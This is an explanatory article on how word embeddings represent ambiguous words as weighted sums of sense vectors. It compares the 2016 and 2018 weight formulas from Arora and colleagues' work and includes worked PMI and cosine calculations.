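# Word embeddings as sums of word-sense vectors: the linear superposition result and what it showed

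## What is a word embedding, and why are ambiguous words a problem for it?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the other words that appear near that word in a large collection of text. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors, so a program can compare their meanings with arithmetic. In the classic form, which became popular around 2013, each spelling gets exactly one vector, which stays the same in every sentence once training ends.

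Many words have more than one meaning. Linguists often reserve the term "polysemous" for words whose meanings are related, but research on embeddings mostly applies it to any word form with several senses, related or not. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the vector of such a word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, and that a program can recover the senses from that vector. This contradicted what most people in the field then believed about single vectors.

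### From neighbouring words to vectors

The underlying idea is usually credited to the linguist John Rupert Firth, who wrote in 1957 that you know a word by the company it keeps. Zelig Harris had made much the same point three years earlier, observing that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same contexts, so we consider them synonyms.

To turn this into numbers, a program slides a window along the text and counts how often each pair of words appears in it together. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) did this in *RAND-WALK*, the paper that supplied the theory for the later work on senses. They used a window of ten tokens (roughly, words) on each side of the word in focus. Their text was a copy of the English Wikipedia with about 3 billion tokens, and they ignored words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, which left a vocabulary of 68,430. A table with one row and one column for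 each of those words has about 4.7 billion cells.

Raw counts are a poor guide to meaning, because very common words turn up next to everything. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed as a measure of how strongly two words go together. For words w and w′ it is

PMI(w, w′) = log [ p(w, w′) / ( p(w) · p(w′) ) ]

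where p(w, w′) is the probability of finding both words in one window, and p(w) and p(w′) are the probabilities of finding each of them at all.

Take an invented collection of a million windows. "Tie" appears in 1,000 of them and "silk" in 2,000. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, chance alone would put them together in about two windows. Suppose they actually share 40. That is twenty times the chance figure, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. Now suppose that "the" appears in 600,000 windows and shares 600 of them with "tie". The raw count is fifteen times higher than the count for "silk", but 600 is exactly what chance predicts, so the PMI is zero. Mohammad and Hirst, in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness*, read the scale in the same way: a value near zero means that two events occur together about as often as their separate probabilities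 would lead one to expect, and a value well above zero indicates a strong correlation. (They take logarithms to base 2, which only stretches the scale.)

A row of 68,430 PMI values is already a vector, but a very long one. Modern embeddings compress these rows, giving each word a much shorter vector, of 300 numbers for example, such that the inner product of two words' vectors is close to their PMI. The inner product is the sum you get by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The match is only approximate. When Arora and colleagues trained vectors directly on PMI, the weighted average error per pair of words was 17%.

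Of the several methods for learning such vectors, three recur in the work on senses. The best known is word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced at Google in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. It was attractive because it was fast, learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes a variant called skip-gram, which trains the vectors to predict which words appear nearby. Each word has two vectors during training, one for when it is the word in focus and one for when it is a neighbour, and people normally keep the first as the embedding. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) explains that the training pulls the embeddings of words with similar contexts towards each other.

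Skip-gram never computes a PMI table, but Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that the common version of it would produce inner products equal to PMI minus a constant if the vectors could have as many dimensions as needed. In practice the number of dimensions is limited, and *RAND-WALK* was partly meant to explain why vectors with few dimensions behave in much the same way.

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues published in 2014, fits the logarithm of each word pair's co-occurrence count with the inner product of the two vectors, plus a learned correction for each word. Arora and colleagues derived the third method, SN (for "squared norm"), from their own model of text. SN fits the same logarithm with the squared length of the sum of the two vectors, plus a constant. That squared length includes the inner product and the squared length of each vector, so SN closely resembles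 GloVe with the corrections tied to the vectors' lengths. Its weighted average error was 5%. The main experiments on word senses used 300-dimensional SN vectors, but the word-sense method also worked on word2vec and GloVe vectors, with some loss.

### The geometry

A list of 300 numbers is also a point in a space with 300 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The arrow has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and a direction. Direction matters more for meaning, and the standard way to compare the directions of two arrows is cosine similarity, their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their inner product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

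A weighted sum of vectors multiplies each vector by its own number and adds the results entry by entry. The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. Two vectors that are not on the same line span a plane, three normally span a three-dimensional slice of the space, and so on. A word's vector is a weighted sum of certain others if it lies in their span, and approximately a weighted sum if it lies near their span. One way to measure nearness is the cosine between the vector and the closest direction in the span.

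In high-dimensional space, unlike in two or three dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular. Suppose two random vectors in 300 dimensions each have length 1. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 300 entries add up to 1, and its direction is random, so each square averages 1/300. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√300, or about 0.06. By the same reasoning, the cosine between a random vector and the span of three others is typically about √(3/300), or 0.1.

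Words that occur in similar text, such as "trousers" and "blouse", have vectors that point in similar directions. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 or 0.7 between two word vectors is very unlikely to be an accident. For the same reason, the space can hold many thousands of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, though only 300 that are exactly so.

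### One vector for every meaning of "tie"

Arora and colleagues' usual example is "tie", which can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. The program that learns the vectors distinguishes words only by their spelling, so it combines the counts of neighbouring words for all three senses into one row and learns one vector from it. This vector should have a large inner product with the vectors for "blouse", "scoreline" and "knot", although those words have little to do with one another.

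The invented figures for "silk" show how mixing senses weakens an association. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 windows with "tie" use the clothing sense, and nearly all of the 40 co-occurrences with "silk" fall among them. If someone had marked those 300 uses as a separate word before training, chance would predict 0.6 co-occurrences with "silk", and the PMI would be about 4.2. Without that marking, the PMI is 3.0, so the association is weaker but still clear. Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 windows use the clothing sense, and "silk" appears in those windows at the same rate as before. "Tie" and "silk" then appear together about three times where chance predicts two, and the PMI drops to roughly 0.5, which would be hard to tell from noise in a real text collection. A rare sense is therefore at a disadvantage before any vector has been learned, and how much of it the vector retains turns out to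 be the hardest question about the approach.

In the table of raw counts, each neighbour's count for "tie" is the sum of its counts for the separate senses. But PMI takes a logarithm, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Training then compresses the table into 300 dimensions by a process that is also far from linear. There was therefore no obvious reason to expect the vector for "tie" to be a sum of vectors for its senses.

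Most researchers assumed that a single vector didn't capture the separate senses of an ambiguous word. Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, called it "problematic" to encode a word's meaning in a single vector. "Club" is similar to both "bat" and "association", but "bat" and "association" are not similar to each other. If similarity is closeness in space, that looks impossible, because two points that are both close to a third can't be very far apart. Their experiments used weighted counts of neighbouring words, an older kind of vector than word2vec's. When "cell" appeared in a sentence about a man in prison, the word closest to its single vector was still "protein". Human raters saw no significant difference between a single vector and a set of several when a word appeared in its majority sense. They preferred the set for minority senses,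 which Reisinger and Mooney attributed to a single vector mainly reflecting the majority sense.

The criticism had grown stronger by 2015, when Iacobacci, Pilehvar and Navigli wrote in *SENSEMBED* that word embeddings are "by their very nature unable to capture polysemy" because they conflate different meanings into one representation. Arora and colleagues quoted that sentence as representative of the general view. The preferred solution was to learn several vectors for each word.

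The sentence in *SENSEMBED* combines two claims. The first, that a word's meanings are conflated, is true by construction because each spelling has one vector. The second, that the vector therefore fails to capture those meanings, does not follow from the geometry. Suppose the "bat" and "association" senses of "club" are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each. "Club" can therefore be close to both senses while they remain as different from each other as two random directions, so the triangle argument is much weaker in 300 dimensions than it seems when drawn on paper. With three perpendicular senses in equal parts, the cosine with each is still 0.58. These examples show only that an ambiguous word's vector could lie in such a place, not that training puts it there.

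Later evidence suggests that the complaint was partly right. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict, from a noun's vector alone, which broad classes the noun can refer to, such as food and organisation for "apple". They found that a single vector generally represents a word's frequent senses well, but not its rare ones. Losing the rare senses did little harm on five common language-processing benchmarks, apparently because those tasks hardly need them.

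### What counts as a sense

All of this assumes that we can identify a word's senses, and the literature has no single way to do so. Arora and colleagues follow Firth in defining senses by context, so two uses of a word have different senses if and only if their contexts involve different distributions of words. By this definition, "tie" the piece of clothing and "tie" the physical act are clearly separate senses, even though the clothing is named after the act.

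The definition also separates uses that many people would keep together. A footnote in the paper gives the example of "paint" in "paint the wall" and "paint a mural". An English speaker might well say the sense is the same, since both involve putting paint on a surface. But one would expect words like "ladder" and "roller" near the first phrase, and "artist" and "commission" near the second. The paper accepts that these are two senses if a sense is a distribution of neighbouring words, and acknowledges that the matter is controversial.

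Reisinger and Mooney were more cautious about the word "sense". They grouped the occurrences of a word into clusters by the words around them. One cluster for "position" was about hurricanes, and its typical words included "winds", "gust" and "intensity". Few dictionaries would list that as a meaning of "position". They therefore claimed only that the clusters capture meaningful variation in how people use a word, without assuming that they matched traditional senses.

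Others start from a list of senses that people have drawn up. Iacobacci and colleagues took their senses from BabelNet, a large resource that merges the dictionary-like database WordNet with Wikipedia and other sources, and used a program to tag Wikipedia's text with them. This gives each sense a definition and a place among related senses, which a cluster of neighbours lacks. But the results depend on the list and on the accuracy of the tagging, and rare senses still have little evidence. The intended sense of "orthodontist" occurred only 70 times in the tagged text, and its vector was poor. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a much coarser list, with 34 classes such as "food" and "person" in place of senses, so two people who share a name count as one sense.

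The choice of standard affects what any test of the 2016 claim can show. A method that splits "paint" into two senses is wrong by the standard of a dictionary that gives it one entry, but correct by the standard of neighbouring words. There is a practical argument for using the second standard for vectors learned purely from text, because neighbouring words are the only information available in training. If two meanings of a word had exactly the same neighbouring words, no method could tell them apart from the word's vector, even if a dictionary clearly distinguished them.

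## What does the result say about the vector of an ambiguous word?

If a word's vector is a sum of the vectors its senses "would have had", we need a way to say what those vectors are. Arora and colleagues defined them with a thought experiment. For "tie" it has four steps:

1. Train vectors on the text collection in the usual way, with "tie" as one word.
2. Go through the text by hand and replace each "tie" with a new word according to its sense: "tie1" for the clothing, "tie2" for the drawn match and "tie3" for the physical act.
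3. Train vectors for the three new words on the relabelled text, keeping the vectors of all other words exactly as they were after step 1.
4. Compare the vector for "tie" with the vectors for "tie1", "tie2" and "tie3".

Step 3 keeps the other vectors fixed because training determines only the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. Rotating a whole set of vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the set fits the text equally well. Two separate training runs can therefore produce the same arrangement rotated differently, and comparing a sum of vectors from one run with a vector from the other would be meaningless. If the vectors for "blouse" and "scoreline" stay fixed, the new vectors are trained relative to them, and all four vectors for "tie" belong to the same space.

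The sense vectors are usually hypothetical, because nobody is likely to label every ambiguous word in 3 billion tokens by hand. Arora and colleagues point out that older methods, such as Reisinger and Mooney's, come close to the thought experiment by clustering a word's occurrences to guess their senses automatically. Another option is to merge two real words into an artificial ambiguous word, or pseudoword, whose two "senses" already have vectors.

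### The linearity assertion

Arora and colleagues' prediction for step 4, which they call the linearity assertion, is

v(tie) ≈ α₁ · v(tie1) + α₂ · v(tie2) + α₃ · v(tie3) + …

where v(tie) is the vector for "tie" and the weights α₁, α₂, α₃ are numbers that are not negative. The assertion, together with what the paper adds about the weights, amounts to three claims of increasing strength, and someone could accept the weaker ones without the stronger.

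The weakest claim is that the word's vector lies near the span of its sense vectors, with any weights allowed, including negative ones. This is still a strong restriction. A random vector would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the span of three sense vectors, so a cosine close to 1 would need an explanation.

A stronger claim is that the weights are non-negative. If the weight for the clothing sense were negative, the vector for "tie" would point away from "blouse" and "trousers", as though "tie" appeared near those words less often than expected by chance. Sums with non-negative weights fill only a quarter of the plane spanned by two perpendicular sense vectors, and an eighth of the space spanned by three.

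The third and strongest claim is that the weights follow a known function of how often the word is used in each sense. This lets you calculate from the frequencies alone how much of each sense the vector should retain. Without the function, you would know only that every sense contributes something, and a rare sense's contribution could be too small to matter. Only this claim changed between versions of the paper.

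### Two formulas for the weights

Arora and colleagues first posted the paper as a preprint on 14 January 2016 and revised it on 21 July that year. They didn't revise it again until July 2018, so anyone who looked up the preprint in those two years would have found the older theory. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* received the paper in November 2017 and a revision in March 2018, and published it in July 2018. Arora and colleagues posted three revisions of the preprint within a week that month and a final one in December.

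Take a word with two senses, and let r be the number of times the commoner sense occurs for each occurrence of the rarer one. The July 2016 version gives the commoner sense a weight of about 1 and the rarer sense a weight of about

1 − c · log₁₀(r), with c ≈ 0.5.

Experiments with pseudowords gave the value of c, and a theoretical argument based on PMI explained why the weight should fall with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. The rarer sense has a weight of 1 when the senses are equally common, and it loses 0.5 each time the ratio grows tenfold, reaching zero at a hundred to one. Beyond that the formula gives a negative weight, which would contradict the second claim, so it is meaningful only up to a ratio of about 100.

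The 2018 version replaces this with a theorem. If the two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, their weights are

f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) and f₂ / (f₁ + f₂).

Under the theorem's assumed model of how text is generated, the difference between an ambiguous word's vector and the weighted sum of its sense vectors shrinks to zero as the text collection grows. Each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, so the weights add up to 1 and the sum is a weighted average of the sense vectors.

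Only the 2018 formula is a "frequency-weighted sum", though people often describe the result in general that way. In the 2016 formula, the rarer sense gets far more than its proportional share of the weight for most frequency ratios. Arora and colleagues suggested in their 2016 conclusion that the logarithm was key to the method's success because it gave less frequent senses this disproportionately large weight. In the 2018 theorem the weights are exactly proportional to frequency, so this can no longer explain the method's success.

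### A sense that accounts for one use in ten

Suppose one of a word's two senses is nine times as common as the other, and the two sense vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The base-10 logarithm of 9 is about 0.95, so the 2016 weights are 1 for the common sense and 0.52 for the rare one. The word's vector then has a length of √(1² + 0.52²), or about 1.13, and its cosine with the rare sense is 0.52/1.13, or 0.46.

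The 2018 weights are 0.9 for the common sense and 0.1 for the rare one, which gives the word's vector a length of √(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.91. Its cosine is 0.11 with the rare sense and 0.99 with the common sense, so it points in almost the same direction as the common sense's vector.

The same calculation for other ratios gives these figures:

| Common uses per rare use | Rare sense's weight, 2016 | Cosine with rare sense, 2016 | Rare sense's weight, 2018 | Cosine with rare sense, 2018 |
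|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the senses are equally common, the 2016 and 2018 formulas give vectors that point in the same direction. The 2016 vector is twice as long, but this doesn't affect cosine similarity. The direction depends on the ratio between the two weights. When one sense is nine times as common as the other, the rare sense has 0.52 of the common sense's weight under the 2016 formula and 0.11 under the 2018 formula.

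Two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.06. A cosine of 0.46 is about eight times that, so it would almost never arise by chance, but 0.11 is less than twice the typical size. If a program compared the word's vector with 2,000 random directions, roughly the number of candidates that Arora and colleagues used, about 55 of them would match it at least as well as a rare sense with a cosine of 0.11. Real candidates aren't random, so this number is only a rough guide, but a simple search for the closest directions could easily miss the rare sense. The rare sense's cosine falls to the typical chance level at a ratio of about 17 to 1 under the 2018 formula and about 77 to 1 under the 2016 formula.

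A more careful program would first subtract the common sense and then examine what was left. If it had the exact vector for the common sense, even a weight of 0.1 for the rare sense might be enough, since almost nothing else would remain. In practice it has only an approximation. Suppose its best estimate of the common sense's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one. Under the 2018 weights, subtracting as much of this direction as possible leaves a remnant of the common sense with a length of about 0.39, nearly four times the rare sense's 0.1. The program could easily mistake this remnant for another sense, for example if the remnant pointed towards a neighbouring topic. Under the 2016 weights, the remnant is about 0.44 and the rare sense's part is 0.52, so the rare sense would still be larger.

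Both calculations assume sense vectors of equal length, which probably makes the rare sense's cosine too high. In *On the Curious Case of $\ell_2$ norm of Sense Embeddings*, Zhou and Bollegala (2022) trained vectors on SemCor, a text collection with word senses marked by hand. They found that the squared length of a sense's vector (the square of its ℓ₂ norm) tends to rise with the logarithm of the sense's frequency, with a correlation of about 0.44 for both GloVe and skip-gram, though the relationship was weaker for rare words. The longest of a word's skip-gram sense vectors belonged to its most frequent sense 95.6% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a random choice. If the rare sense's squared length were half that of the common sense, its cosine with the word's vector at a nine-to-one frequency ratio would drop from 0.46 to 0.35 under the 2016 formula, and from 0.11 to 0.08 under the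 2018 one.

When the two senses are related, the rare one is hard to detect for a different reason. If their vectors had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the word's vector would have a cosine of about 0.58 with the rare sense under the 2018 weights. That is much higher than 0.11, but a word with only the common sense would already have a cosine of 0.5 with the rare sense. Most of the 0.58 would come from the similarity between the senses, and a program would have to detect the small difference that the rare sense makes.

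### Which formula is closer to real vectors?

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues came close to carrying out the thought experiment on real text. They used links between Wikipedia articles as labels. An occurrence of "apple" counted as food if it linked to the article about the fruit, and as an organisation if it linked to the article about the company. They trained one vector for "apple" as a whole and a separate vector for each of these two classes, using 550 million tokens. They then built two artificial vectors for each ambiguous word by adding up its class vectors, once with the 2018 weights and once with equal weights.

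They tested their classifiers on all three kinds of vector and measured performance with F1, which combines how many of a classifier's answers are correct with how many of the right answers it finds. A perfect score is 1. With 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors and the best classifier, the ordinary trained vector scored 0.787, the frequency-weighted sum 0.752 and the equal-weight sum 0.832. The order was the same for both training methods, all four vector sizes and all three classifier types they tried.

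If trained vectors were frequency-weighted sums, the first two scores should have been about the same. The trained vector seems to retain more information about a word's classes than a sum with the 2018 weights would, but less than an equally weighted sum. This would fit the 2016 formula, in which weights fall more slowly than frequencies. Noise in the class vectors is unlikely to explain the gap, because the equally weighted sum uses the same class vectors and scores higher than both. But the evidence for the 2016 formula is indirect, because a classifier's score doesn't measure a weight and the classes are coarse.

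Vector lengths offer another hint, which favors the 2016 formula. Earlier work had found that more frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and Zhou and Bollegala found the same for word senses. "Tie" occurs more often than any one of its senses, so its vector should tend to be longer than theirs. That is impossible under the 2018 formula, because an average of several vectors can't be longer than the longest of them. Under the 2016 formula, the vector of a word with two perpendicular senses is longer than the vector of its more common sense whenever that sense is less than 100 times as frequent as the other. However, a correlation of 0.44 between frequency and length leaves room for many exceptions, so this argument is weak on its own.

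### Why the formula cannot reveal a word's senses

Even if the linearity assertion were exactly true, you couldn't use it to find the senses of "tie" from the vector for "tie" alone, because the formula contains one known vector and several unknown ones. For a word with two senses and 300-dimensional vectors, there are 300 known numbers and 600 unknown ones, not counting the weights.

A vector alone does not determine which vectors were added to produce it. For example, (4, 2) is 4 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (0, 1), but it is also 2 times (1, 1) plus 2 times (1, 0). There are infinitely many other ways to write it with positive weights.

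Even if you knew the weights, the formula alone would not determine the sense vectors. Suppose the two senses of "tie" had weights of 0.9 and 0.1. You could choose any vector as the common sense, such as the vector for "volcano", multiply it by 0.9 and subtract the result from the vector for "tie". If you then used ten times the remainder as the rare sense, the weighted sum would exactly equal the vector for "tie", even though "volcano" is not one of its senses.

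The missing information has to come from other words. "Shoe" and "jacket" also occur in text about clothing, so a direction that represents the clothing sense of "tie" should help to build their vectors too. A direction chosen only to make the sum work for "tie" would probably be useless for any other word. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a limited set of directions that the whole vocabulary could share. They used sparse coding, which builds each word's vector from only a few of these directions.

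## Why would the training produce a sum of sense vectors?

Counts of neighbouring words add up exactly. Suppose the 1,000 windows around "tie" split into 300 for the clothing, 200 for the drawn match and 500 for the physical act. The probability of finding some other word x in a window around "tie" is then

p(x | tie) = 0.3 · p(x | tie1) + 0.2 · p(x | tie2) + 0.5 · p(x | tie3).

Each window of text around an ambiguous word is also a window around one of its senses, so the distribution of words around the ambiguous word is always the average of the distributions around its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If training turned that distribution into a vector by a linear operation, the word's vector would be the same weighted average of its sense vectors, and the 2018 formula would follow directly. But PMI involves a logarithm, which is not linear, and training adjusts tens of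 thousands of vectors together with no guarantee of finding the best arrangement.

### What the logarithm does to a mixture

The training is the smaller obstacle. Arora and colleagues note that fitting all the vectors is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, although standard optimisation seems to work in practice. But the thought experiment fixes every vector except those of "tie" and its senses. If the objective is to match inner products to PMI by least squares, finding one vector while the others stay fixed is ordinary linear regression, which has a single best answer. The vector that "tie" received in joint training must also be that answer, because otherwise further training would still improve it.

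Regression is linear in its targets. If the PMI values for "tie" were a weighted sum of the PMI values for its senses, the vector for "tie" would be the same weighted sum of the sense vectors, however difficult the joint training had been. (Strictly, each neighbour would need the same weight in every regression, whereas real objectives give frequent pairs more weight.)

The logarithm does more damage. Take a word whose rare sense accounts for a tenth of its uses, and a neighbour that has nothing to do with the common sense, so that it appears near that sense exactly as often as chance predicts. If the neighbour appears near the rare sense R times as often as chance predicts, it appears near the word as a whole 0.1 · R + 0.9 times as often. The logarithms of these two numbers are the neighbour's PMI with the rare sense and with the whole word:

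| Rate near the rare sense, relative to chance | PMI with the rare sense | PMI with the whole word | Share of the PMI that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.39 | 0.52 |

When x is small, log(1 + x) is nearly equal to x, so weak associations mix almost in proportion to frequency. For the weak associations in the first row, the share that remains is 0.11, close to the weight of 0.10 that the 2018 formula gives a sense with a tenth of the uses. For the strong associations in the last row, it is 0.52, which is the weight under the 2016 formula. A word's vector has to fit strong and weak neighbours together, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which kind will dominate.

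### Text as a random walk

The 2018 argument gets around the logarithm by assuming a process that generates text. The process comes from *RAND-WALK*, where Arora and colleagues added movement to an earlier topic model by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. At each point in the text there is a discourse vector c, a direction that stands for what the text is about at that point. It shifts only slightly from one word to the next, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same discourse. Each word w has a fixed vector v(w), and the probability that w comes next is

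p(w | c) = exp(c · v(w)) / Z(c).

Z(c), the normaliser, is the sum of exp(c · v) over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential makes words whose vectors point towards c much more likely than others. A word whose inner product with c is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely. When Arora and colleagues fitted the model to text such as Wikipedia, a typical discourse concentrated its probability on about 100 words.

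Two further assumptions make the mathematics tractable. The first is that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning they point evenly in all directions, as random vectors would. The second is that the discourse vector visits all directions equally over a long text. Z(c) is then almost the same for nearly every c, because chance variations tend to cancel in a sum of tens of thousands of terms, and because no direction of c gives a systematically larger sum when the word vectors are evenly spread.

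Once Z is a constant, the probability that w and w′ appear together is an average of exp(c · (v(w) + v(w′))) over all discourses, divided by Z². For a random direction c in d dimensions, the inner product in the exponent has almost a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, whose variance is the squared length of v(w) + v(w′) divided by d. The average of the exponential of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² is exp(σ²/2). This gives

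log p(w) ≈ ‖v(w)‖² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v(w) + v(w′)‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The squared length of a sum is the two squared lengths plus twice the inner product, so subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from the second line leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v(w) · v(w′) / d.

The model therefore explains why inner products should approximate PMI even with few dimensions. It also predicts that the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, and the two had a correlation of 0.75 in Arora and colleagues' SN vectors. The model fits PMI less well than the joint probability because PMI is a small difference between large quantities, and the model's error can be about as large as that difference.

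### Theorem 1: a word's vector from its neighbours

Arora and colleagues altered the model in 2018 to handle word senses. In the new version, called the Gaussian walk, one discourse vector c generates a whole window of n words. It comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, whose spread can differ by direction, so some topics can be more common than others. The vector can also have any length, and a longer c makes the exponentials larger, so the normaliser becomes Z · exp(‖c‖²), which still doesn't depend on the direction of c.

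Theorem 1 connects a word's vector to the vectors of the words around it. The proof is easiest to follow one axis at a time, with the axes chosen so that the discourse vector varies independently along each. In the steps below, λ is the discourse vector's variance along one axis, and c and v stand for single entries along that axis.

1. Suppose you see only the word w and want to guess the discourse. By Bayes' rule, the probability of c given w is proportional to the probability of w given c times the probability of c. The exponent of this product contains c · v(w) from the word, −c² from the normaliser and −c²/2λ from the spread of discourses. An exponent of that form belongs to a Gaussian, and its mean is λ · v(w) / (1 + 2λ).
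2. Now suppose you see all n words in the window. Each contributes its own c · v and its own −c², so the mean becomes λ · (v(w₁) + … + v(wₙ)) / (1 + 2nλ).
3. Average the second guess over all windows that contain w. By the law of total expectation, the result must equal the first guess, which used w alone.
4. Set the two equal and solve for v(w). The answer is (n + 2nλ) / (1 + 2nλ) times the average vector of the words in windows that contain w.

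Collecting these factors for every axis gives a matrix A, and the theorem is

v(w) ≈ A × (average vector of the words in windows containing w).

The matrix is the same for every word. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the mean of the resulting Gaussian is a linear function of that sum, so no logarithm appears in the result.

With a window of 10 words, A multiplies a direction with λ = 10 by 210/201, or about 1.04, and a direction with λ = 0.01 by 10.2/1.2, or 8.5. So A barely changes the directions of common discourses but greatly enlarges those of rare ones. This rescaling is needed because a plain average of neighbours is biased towards whatever is common everywhere, since nearly every window contains words like "the" and "of", whether its subject is neckties or football.

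The window includes w itself, so v(w) appears on both sides of the theorem's equation. Solving for v(w) removes the apparent circularity. Along each axis, the entry of v(w) is 1 + 1/(2λ) times the average entry of the other words in the window. That factor is 1.05 for λ = 10 and 51 for λ = 0.01, so the correction for common directions is stronger than it appears from the entries of A.

In the original random walk, all directions are equally common. Arora and colleagues note that A is then the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

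### Theorem 2: from neighbours to senses

The sum of senses follows from Theorem 1. For a word with two senses, we can take a large sample of windows containing it, average the word vectors in each window, and apply A to each average. By Theorem 1, the average of the results over all the windows estimates the word's vector. Averaging only over the windows that use one sense estimates that sense's vector. The overall average is the average of the two groups weighted by their sizes, so the word's vector is approximately a sum of the two sense vectors with the 2018 weights.

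The argument applies Theorem 1 to "tie" and to each of its senses, which requires all of them to fit the model, but they can't all fit it exactly. In any discourse, the probability of "tie" is the sum of the probabilities of its senses. If each sense's probability is proportional to an exponential, the probability of "tie" is proportional to a sum of exponentials. When the sense vectors point in different directions, no single vector for "tie" can reproduce that sum in every discourse.

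The earlier objection about vector lengths is stronger for the random walk. Length only tends to rise with frequency in real vectors, but it must do so in the random walk. The word "tie" occurs more often than any one of its senses, so its vector should be longer than any of its sense vectors, but a weighted average of those vectors can't be longer than the longest of them. The Gaussian walk has the same problem with a slightly different measure of length.

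The argument shows that applying A to the average context of "tie" gives the frequency-weighted sum of the results for its senses. It doesn't show that training puts the vector for "tie" at that point, which depends on how much harm the poor fit does.

### The 2016 derivation

In the 2016 version, Arora and colleagues worked directly with PMI. They considered a pseudoword built from two unrelated words, w₁ and w₂, with w₁ occurring r times as often as w₂, and assumed that the two words have no neighbours in common.

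If a neighbour appears only near w₁, it occurs with the pseudoword as often as it did with w₁. But the pseudoword is 1 + 1/r times as frequent as w₁ was, so the PMI falls by log(1 + 1/r). For a neighbour that appears only near w₂, the pseudoword is 1 + r times as frequent as w₂ was, and the PMI falls by log(1 + r). When w₁ is nine times as frequent as w₂, the PMI falls by about 0.11 for w₁'s neighbours and 2.30 for w₂'s.

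The other vectors stay fixed, so the pseudoword's vector is the solution of a least-squares regression. The regression's targets fall into two separate blocks, one for the neighbours of each original word. Because the solution is linear in the targets, it is the sum of a vector fitted to the first block and a vector fitted to the second. Each of these is roughly a scaled-down copy of the corresponding original word's vector.

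Subtracting a constant from every PMI value is roughly the same as multiplying them all by a weight only if the PMI values in a block are about the same size. Suppose they are all near 4.6. Subtracting 2.30 halves them, for a weight of 0.50, close to the 0.52 given by the 2016 formula. On this reading, the measured constant of about 0.5 means that the rare word's weight reaches zero when dilution subtracts as much as a typical strong PMI value. In the formula this happens at a ratio of 100, whose natural logarithm is 4.6.

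The assumption of separate neighbours is too strict near that limit, because unrelated words still occur together at about the chance rate. In the invented example where 10 of the 1,000 windows with "tie" used the clothing sense, "silk" had a PMI of 4.2 with that sense. The 2016 shift would reduce this by 4.6, giving "silk" a PMI of −0.4 with "tie" across all its senses, but chance co-occurrences with the other senses keep that PMI at about 0.5.

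### Why the derivations give different weights

The 2018 argument counts every occurrence of the word equally, so a sense that supplies a tenth of the windows supplies a tenth of the average. The 2016 argument fits one number for each neighbouring word. That number is a logarithm, so a tenfold dilution subtracts 2.3 from it, which a strong association can survive. The two arguments give different weights because an ambiguous word doesn't fit the random-walk model. If "tie" and its senses could all fit the model, both arguments would apply and their weights would have to agree.

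For SN, GloVe and vectors fitted to PMI, the 2016 argument has the advantage of starting from a quantity similar to the one the program fits. But in SN, Arora and colleagues weight each pair by its number of co-occurrences, up to a cap such as 100, so a neighbour seen 20 times with "tie" has a fifth of the influence of one seen 100 times. Neighbours typical of a rare sense tend to have low counts, so this should make the rare sense's weight in the vector lower than the 2016 figure.

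The 2018 formula works better for related senses. If we split the occurrences of a word at random into two "senses" with identical contexts, both sense vectors should equal the word's own vector. The 2018 weights add up to 1 and reproduce that vector exactly, but the 2016 weights add up to 2 when the groups are equally large, so they predict a vector twice as long. The 2016 argument excludes this case by assuming that the senses have separate neighbours, which is reasonable for two words merged at random but much less so for the senses of "paint".

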